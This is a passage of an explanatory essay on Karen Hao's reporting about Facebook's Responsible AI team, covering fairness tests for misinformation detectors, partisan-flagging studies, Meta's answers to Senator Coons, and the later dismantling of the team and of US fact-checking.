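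Bakalar and colleagues reject this kind of rule, writing that removing an equal fraction of every group's posts, regardless of how much bullying each group engages in, is "not a viable approach" for a real moderation system. They also reject the milder demand for equal error rates, which would usually require more leniency toward the group that breaks the rules more often, as though its bullying did less harm. Equal error rates would also be easy to exploit. If Facebook equalized the rate of missed cases, bad actors could lower their group's miss rate by flooding the platform with obvious harassment that the detector always catches. Facebook would then have to be more lenient with the rest of the group's posts.

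Facebook could have decided that wrongly flagging a conservative was especially harmful, perhaps because of the political reaction. In the formula, treating a false alarm as more harmful lowers c and so raises the threshold. The paper allows such a decision if someone makes it explicitly. For the vaccine detector, executives would have had to argue that false medical claims do less harm when conservatives post them, or that offending conservatives hurts the company more. Neither argument is easy to defend in public, and calling the demand "fairness" meant executives didn't have to make one.

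Hao writes that this kind of intervention happened "countless other times", and mostly cites newspaper reports as support. The Washington Post reported in 2020 that Kaplan's team had undermined efforts against election interference and polarization, arguing that those efforts could contribute to anti-conservative bias. According to the New York Times, policy executives used similar arguments before the 2020 election to veto or weaken proposals to reduce the spread of hateful and damaging content. A spokesperson for Kaplan's team denied there was a pattern, telling Hao that these were "all individual instances" that the newspapers had mischaracterized. He declined to comment on the record about the retraining of misinformation models.

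The magazine's correction that Kaplan had not used Fairness Flow matters because, if he had, the Responsible AI team's own tool would have been implicated in weakening the detectors. Hao also acknowledges that many of the incidents happened before Facebook adopted the tool. She warns that Fairness Flow "could simply systematize" the policy team's approach, but she doesn't report that it did.

Members of the policy team misused the language of fairness, and the research on fairness did not cause the harm. Responsible AI's guidance would have allowed an accurate vaccine-misinformation detector to launch even if it flagged more conservatives than liberals. But the Responsible AI team could not make anyone follow this guidance. Hao's broader complaint, that Facebook focused on reducing bias while neglecting ranking, does not depend on this episode.

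### Could the policy team have been right?

The policy team had some reason to be concerned. In the invented example, the detector wrongly flags 50 of A's 9,500 true posts and 10 of B's 9,900. A true post from group A is therefore about five times as likely to be flagged as one from group B, even though 90% of the detector's flags are right in both groups. People in group A who never post anything false could reasonably resent this. Bakalar and colleagues reply that false-alarm rates also depend on irrelevant things, such as how often a group posts "Happy birthday!", but that won't satisfy someone whose true post has disappeared.

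A more serious worry is that the labels may be biased. A detector learns what misinformation is from posts that people have labeled, and the equal-threshold test uses labels too. Suppose left-leaning labelers marked 50% of conservatives' posts at the cut-off as false, when careful checking would confirm only 30%. If they correctly marked 50% of liberals' posts at the cut-off as false, the test would show equal treatment even though the detector is stricter with conservatives. Relying on "public consensus" does little to prevent this bias when the public disagrees about the facts.

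Bakalar and colleagues recognize this problem and propose a way to check labelers for bias. They have an expert review some of the posts that ordinary labelers have judged, count each kind of mistake the labelers made, and estimate how much evidence the labelers seem to require before calling a post a violation. Labelers who require less evidence for one group's posts are biased against that group. The method assumes that the expert is right, so it cannot detect a bias that the expert shares.

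Later researchers have tried to get around this by asking politically mixed groups to do the judging. MIT Sloan's press release *Social media users’ actions, rather than biased policies, could drive differences* (2024) summarizes a *Nature* paper by Mohsen Mosleh and colleagues. They sampled 9,000 Twitter users who had shared election hashtags in October 2020, half supporting Trump and half supporting Joe Biden. By July 2021 Twitter had suspended 19.6% of the Trump group and 4.5% of the Biden group. The Trump group had also shared four times as many links to low-quality news sites. This held whether professional fact-checkers or politically balanced groups of laypeople rated the sites.

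Unequal suspensions alone are therefore not evidence of a biased platform, though the study does not rule out that Twitter was also biased. David Rand, one of the researchers, cautioned that these users do not represent Americans in general. The study also used ratings of whole news sites, and a poor site can publish a true story.

Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025), in *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, studied individual posts using Community Notes, a system on X in which users propose corrections to posts and other users rate them. X counts a note as helpful only if people who usually disagree with each other rate it well. Between January 2023 and June 2024, posts by Republicans attracted 60% of the proposed notes and 70% of the helpful ones, or 2.3 times as many helpful notes as posts by Democrats. The gap was wider among helpful notes, although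 the need for agreement across the political divide should have narrowed it if it came from Democrats attacking their opponents' posts. Republicans did not outnumber Democrats in a sample of posts from X, so their numbers cannot explain the gap.

The difference was even larger for health posts. Republicans wrote 82% of the health posts with helpful notes, a ratio of about 4.5 to 1, close to the 5 to 1 in the invented example. These notes come from X and date from after the pandemic, when vaccines had become a more partisan subject in the United States, so they cannot establish how accurate Facebook's detector was. But they do show that an accurate detector of health misinformation could easily flag far more conservatives than liberals, so the discrepancy the policy team objected to was weak evidence of bias.

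Facebook could have gathered better evidence by asking reviewers with different politics to judge a sample of the posts that the detector flagged, from both conservatives and liberals, without knowing who had posted them. If the reviewers had confirmed a smaller share of the flags on conservatives' posts than on liberals', the policy team would have had good reason to delay the launch and get the labels fixed. According to the researcher, the team asked only for the discrepancy to be eliminated.

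## Whose job was misinformation: Facebook's answers and what happened to the team

Hao last interviewed Quiñonero in February 2021, a month after the riot at the US Capitol. She asked him what part Facebook had played in the riot and whether it had changed what he thought his team should do. After a long pause, he described his recent work on diversity among the company's AI staff. She asked again, and he said he had no easy answer.

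Hao then asked Quiñonero why his team had never looked at changing the ranking models to limit misinformation and extremism. He said this was other teams' job and that it was "not feasible" for his own to study all those things. When she asked whether the team might do so in future, he said only that this would be "the scope of these types of conversations". Near the end he complained that people often unfairly treated AI as "the culprit", since lies and hate speech would spread on Facebook with or without it. Hao asked whether he really believed that algorithms had done nothing to change the problem. He said he didn't know, then repeated, "Honest to God. I don't know."

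He may have meant it, since researchers still disagree about how much ranking changes people's attitudes, though Facebook's communications director was listening to the call. But Hao's last question was only whether algorithms had made any difference, which is easier to answer. Zuckerberg had published part of the answer in 2018, when he wrote that engagement rises as posts approach the limits of the rules. Ranking models affect how many people see a lie, even though people would certainly lie on Facebook without AI.

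### One team or many

Hao disputes that other teams had the job. Entin and another spokesperson gave her what she describes as a full list of Facebook's other integrity initiatives, the company's term for its work on misinformation, hate speech and polarization. She writes that none of the listed teams had a mandate to work on recommendation systems in ways that might limit misinformation. A spokesperson answered that Facebook divides such work among teams with the right expertise, each dealing with the effects of ranking on misinformation in its own part of the platform.

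Hao's finding is convincing only on a narrow reading, because some people at Facebook did try to limit misinformation through ranking. The news feed's integrity team had backed the Sparing Sharing proposal to curb hyperactive users. Around the 2020 election, the company temporarily used a ranking measure called "news ecosystem quality" to limit false claims about the vote. But nobody seems to have had lasting authority to change what the ranking models maximized. Hao did not publish the list, so her readers cannot check whether some team came closer to having that authority than she thought. However, the spokesperson she quotes did not name such a team, though Facebook had good reason to.

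Schroepfer, the chief technology officer, had given Hao a different account of how the company organizes its work when she asked why he had created a central Responsible AI team instead of telling existing teams to make progress. He said the company sets up a dedicated team with the right leader when an area is important, urgent and "not well-defined". Product teams take on more of the work as the area matures, he said, but the central team is still needed to keep up with the latest research.

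Hao calls this "precisely the opposite" of the spokesperson's answer. By Schroepfer's account, misinformation would still have needed a central team even if, as Facebook could argue, it was a mature area by 2021 and product teams had taken it over.

Shared responsibility can work if each team has a reason to do its share. Hao reports that employees' performance reviews and salaries depended on completing projects, so they learned to drop projects their superiors resisted. A former employee who worked on integrity in 2018 and 2019 was dismayed by the finding that pages that regularly posted political misinformation got the most engagement. Staff had "fully acknowledged" the problem, this person said, "and yet we're still increasing engagement."

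The team's priorities puzzled outside experts. Rumman Chowdhury, whose startup Parity advised companies on the responsible use of AI, read the team's documentation and found its work "oddly removed from Facebook as a product". She was surprised that the team could discuss inclusivity and fairness without discussing "the very real issues happening today". Ellery Roberts Biddle, of the nonprofit Ranking Digital Rights, suspected that companies define "responsible AI" by what they want to care about. She asked whether it would be fair to recommend extremist groups to people as long as everyone got the recommendation. A model that recommends a violent group equally often to men and women, or to Black and white users, can pass a test for equal treatment and still do a great deal of harm.

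The team's narrow scope is defensible, since experts on statistical bias are not necessarily experts on propaganda, and a team responsible for every harm might handle none of them well. This is a better defense of Quiñonero's staff than of Facebook, which had the money to create a second team.

The technology newsletter Platformer also asked, in the subtitle of *Facebook's AI reckoning*, what a Responsible AI team should be responsible for. Walk replied in *Why Facebook's Responsible A.I. Team Needs to Be Able to Lose Money* that such a team could study whatever it liked and still be forbidden to make changes that hurt the business.

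Walk knew the problem from running YouTube's consumer product team. When Google's leaders asked the team to work on revenue as well as growth, he took staff away from improving the comments section. He recalled that everyone wanted better comments, but that they did not count towards a top-level goal such as revenue or uploads.

His solution was to give the Responsible AI team a fixed annual budget of revenue, engagement or growth to "spend" on changes it thought worthwhile, without having to defend each loss. If the budget were 1% of engagement, for example, the team could launch five ranking changes that each reduced engagement by 0.2%. Under the launch rule Hao described, a large enough fall in engagement was grounds for discarding a model.

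Walk saw two weaknesses in this idea. Other teams might recover the lost revenue through changes that did new harm, or they might decide that responsibility was now someone else's job. He suggested that each product team might eventually manage its own budget. Former employees had told Hao that it was hard to win support for work that did not help Facebook grow. A budget would address that problem whichever team held it, while a new mandate for Responsible AI would not have removed it alone.

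### Reactions to the article

LeCun went further than Schroepfer, whose official response rejected only the article's core narrative. In tweets quoted by The Next Web, he called the piece "full of factual errors and incorrect assumptions of ill intent" and accused Hao of neglecting "journalistic fairness". *Social Engagement vs. Social Good*, a summary of the dispute from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that he thought Hao had mischaracterized Quiñonero's role, how his group operates and how Facebook ranks content.

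LeCun had a point about Quiñonero's role, which the article's subheading exaggerated. But the review that VentureBeat reported found no factual error, and the magazine's two printed corrections don't concern who was responsible for ranking.

*Social Engagement vs. Social Good* adds the fairer criticism that the article barely mentioned Facebook's efforts to reduce divisive content and remove hate speech. It cites the company's figure that AI flagged around 95% of the hate speech removed between July and September 2020. But that figure is a share of what Facebook removed, so it doesn't measure how much the company missed. If users published 1,000 hateful posts and Facebook removed 100, 95 of them flagged by AI, the figure would be 95% even though 900 posts stayed up.

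Some retellings accused Facebook of more than Hao had. *Social Engagement vs. Social Good* says the Responsible AI team was building models against disinformation until management redirected the work. Factually introduced its interview with Hao by saying that internal AI teams "were instructed to stop fighting misinformation". Hao's article does describe executives blocking such models, but researchers outside Responsible AI had built them. Her complaint about Responsible AI was that nobody had assigned it to work on misinformation.

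By Hao's account, Facebook released its fairness paper on the day of her article to complement the story rather than rebut it. Facebook's 31 March post about Fairness Flow is more likely to have been a rebuttal. The post listed misinformation and polarization among the issues the company's AI systems affected, and called fairness "one such area of social responsibility". VentureBeat's *AI experts warn Facebook's anti-bias tool is completely insufficient* interpreted the post as pushing back against Hao's claim that the team was irrelevant to Facebook's bigger problems. If so, it was a weak reply, because it described the team's fairness work in detail but said little about who was working on the other issues. Os Keyes, an AI researcher at the University of Washington, told VentureBeat that if the post was a response to recent criticism, it read more like "an effort to pretend it never happened".

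Hao concluded from her reporting that self-regulation cannot work. In a tweet quoted by VentureBeat, she wrote that Facebook "has only ever moved on issues" when outside regulation forced it to or seemed to be coming. "Only ever" is too strong, because Facebook also responds to scandal. By her own account, it created Quiñonero's group in the weeks after the Cambridge Analytica story broke.

Hao was more careful in her interview with Hickey, soon after publication. She blamed "a huge incentive misalignment problem" and said that the pressure to fix it would have to come from outside the company. She was not sure whether Zuckerberg and Quiñonero had explicitly discussed the #StopTheBias campaign at their September 2018 meeting, where Zuckerberg asked about bias in moderation models, but she called the campaign "the context" for the company's investment. Her explanation of Facebook's motive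 therefore rests on the timing, the subject of the meeting and the company's interests, rather than on anything she knows Zuckerberg said about conservatives.

In the same interview, Hao said the medical-misinformation detector was blocked before the pandemic. The researcher who worked on it had told her that Facebook could have quickly adapted it to false claims about COVID vaccines. Hao also regretted writing so little about how Facebook judged some of its misinformation measures by their effect on American politics, although they affected users all over the world.

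### Meta's answers to Senator Coons

Senator Chris Coons asked Facebook about Hao's findings in writing after a Senate hearing on algorithms on 27 April 2021. The company, by then renamed Meta, dated its answers 22 February 2023, almost 22 months after the hearing.

Coons asked which metrics Facebook used to set product teams' goals and pay. At the hearing, Tristan Harris, a critic of the technology industry, had testified that Facebook relied on the number of sessions and growth in seven-day active users, but not time spent. Harris also said the company had briefly tried goals based on social impact, then abandoned them. Coons asked whether this was right and, if so, why Facebook had dropped those goals.

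Meta neither confirmed nor denied any of it. It said that its evaluations were "holistic" and did not depend on a single metric, and referred most follow-up questions back to that answer. Its one example was that it would not consider an organization successful if its changes increased both engagement and problematic content.

Hao had described a harder case, in which a change reduces harmful content but also reduces engagement. Coons asked who resolves such conflicts and how. Meta did not name anyone in its reply, which said that safety was an important part of "overall app health".

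Coons also asked which teams shared responsibility for the effects of ranking on misinformation, and how they coordinated. Meta listed its content reviewers, a Central Integrity team supported by engineers and operations staff, and the policy team that writes the rules. It also said it worked with more than 90 outside fact-checking organizations covering more than 60 languages. Together these groups identified, labeled or removed misinformation. The list fairly describes content moderation, but Coons had asked about ranking, and Meta named no team responsible for what the feed's ranking models promote.

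The existence of a Central Integrity team also complicates Facebook's earlier defense. The company evidently did not object to central teams in principle, since it had one that worked on misinformation. It was unclear whether that team could change ranking when doing so would reduce engagement.

Meta came closest to answering this when it wrote that integrity staff worked inside the app teams and advised them. But it did not explain which changes could skip its Integrity Review or whether reviewers could stop a launch.

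It is hard to judge from these answers how well the arrangement worked. Meta said that hate speech accounted for about two in every 10,000 views on Facebook and Instagram in the third quarter of 2022, but gave no equivalent figure for misinformation. Coons asked whether Meta could estimate the prevalence of prohibited content by type, source or country for internal use. Meta replied that more detailed measurements may often be less accurate, which leaves it unclear whether the company makes them.

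### The end of the Responsible AI team

In June 2021, three months after Hao's article, Facebook (2021) set out five "pillars" of responsible AI: privacy and security, fairness and inclusion, robustness and safety, transparency and control, and accountability and governance. Misinformation was not among them. The post described the Integrity teams as a separate investment meant to "enforce the policies that keep people safe". That description, like Facebook's later answers to Coons, fits moderation better than ranking.

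Some of the work did involve the feed, where Facebook let users turn off personalized ranking and promised to publish more about how ranking worked. The company had also begun to develop a way to assess how AI systems affect society. It had started to add fairness to the goals of every product team in its AI organization, and hoped to require similar goals across the company. Critics had wanted managers to hold product teams accountable for misinformation in the same way when judging their work.

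Quiñonero announced his resignation that summer and left in September 2021. Paul, in *A Top Facebook AI Researcher Departs After Almost a Decade*, quotes him as saying he needed to look after himself and put his family first, so that his wife could study and work. He praised the team's leaders and wrote that responsible AI is "never fully defined and never done". MIT Media Lab's *Media Lab Perspectives* (2021), the announcement of a talk he gave that October, repeats the family reasons and mentions his "9.5 amazing years" at the company. Neither source links his departure to Hao's article.

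His later work went a little further than "I don't know". In August 2022 he and four co-authors published a guide to recommendation algorithms with Harvard's Belfer Center. The Belfer Center's *Technology Primer* refers to "mounting evidence" of harms from social media platforms, including the amplification of misinformation. It says that designing algorithms around human values usually involves trade-offs and unforeseen consequences, and recommends giving outside researchers more access to platforms' data. The guide is a jointly written summary of the field, not an admission by Quiñonero about Facebook. He and Hao also discussed possible solutions at a public Belfer Center event, listed among the materials for EqualAI's podcast interview with him, *Can we meet business goals AND attain responsible AI?*

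After two years at LinkedIn, Quiñonero joined OpenAI and in July 2024 took over its Preparedness team, which studies catastrophic risks such as AI-assisted bioweapons and cyberattacks. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reported in April 2025 that he had left the post some weeks earlier to become an intern on a healthcare team. A spokesperson said OpenAI had put safety governance under a single advisory group and spread the preparedness work across several teams. In OpenAI's *Careers at the Frontier* (2025), Quiñonero said he had asked for the internship himself when Sam Altman, the chief executive, offered him a bigger role, because he had not written code for 15 years and felt he no longer understood what he was managing. By July 2025 he was OpenAI's head of recruiting.

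The groups at Meta that worked on such questions shrank. PC Gamer's *Meta axes internal team responsible for asking 'are we the baddies?'* cited a Wall Street Journal report that the company had disbanded Responsible Innovation, a group separate from Responsible AI. Its more than 20 members, including ethicists, advised product teams on possible harms. For example, they had advised Facebook Dating not to let users filter people by race. In the five-pillars post, Facebook had said it relied on this group to help product teams foresee risks to individuals and society.

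In 2022 Meta described its responsible AI work as covering, among other things, bias in ad delivery, privacy, transparency and more user control over what people see. It again left out misinformation. In 2023 Business Insider reported that layoffs and a reorganization had left the Responsible AI team "a shell of a team", and that its projects had required long negotiations with other groups before anyone could carry them out. That November, The Information reported that Meta had broken up the team, moving most of its members to generative AI products and others to AI infrastructure. Meta said they would continue to support responsible AI across the company. Its work on AI bias would now be spread across the company, as Meta had always claimed its work on misinformation was.

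### The end of fact-checking in the United States

On 7 January 2025 Meta announced it would end its third-party fact-checking program in the United States and replace it with user-written notes modeled on X's Community Notes. Kaplan, whose team had blocked the medical-misinformation detector, was about to succeed Clegg as head of global affairs, and he presented the decision in a company post and on Fox News. Zuckerberg said the fact-checkers had been "too politically biased". Platformer's *Meta surrenders to the right on speech* (2025) quotes a former employee who said the changes, which also loosened the rules on hateful speech, could be "a precursor for genocide".

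The decision affected ranking as well as labels. Under the old program, Meta showed posts that fact-checkers had rated false to fewer people, but a user's note doesn't reduce a post's reach. Kaplan's post also promised to end most demotions of posts that Meta's systems predicted might break the rules. Those demotions resembled the remedy Zuckerberg proposed in his second chart of 2018, which was to use AI to reduce the reach of borderline content. Kaplan argued that the systems made too many mistakes, and estimated that one or two in every ten removals might have been wrong.

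That error rate would be a good reason to improve the systems or require more certainty before acting, but it is a weaker reason to give up outside fact-checking, which relied on human judgment. Notes are also unlikely to produce the political balance that Kaplan's team once demanded of detectors, since notes on X correct Republicans' posts more often than Democrats'.

Meta was also changing the review it had described to Coons. In May 2025 NPR reported, citing internal documents, that the company planned to automate up to 90% of its risk assessments and was considering automating even those on integrity issues such as the spread of falsehoods. Product teams would fill in a questionnaire and usually get an instant decision from an AI system. Meta told NPR that it was automating only low-risk decisions and that people would still assess new and complex problems.
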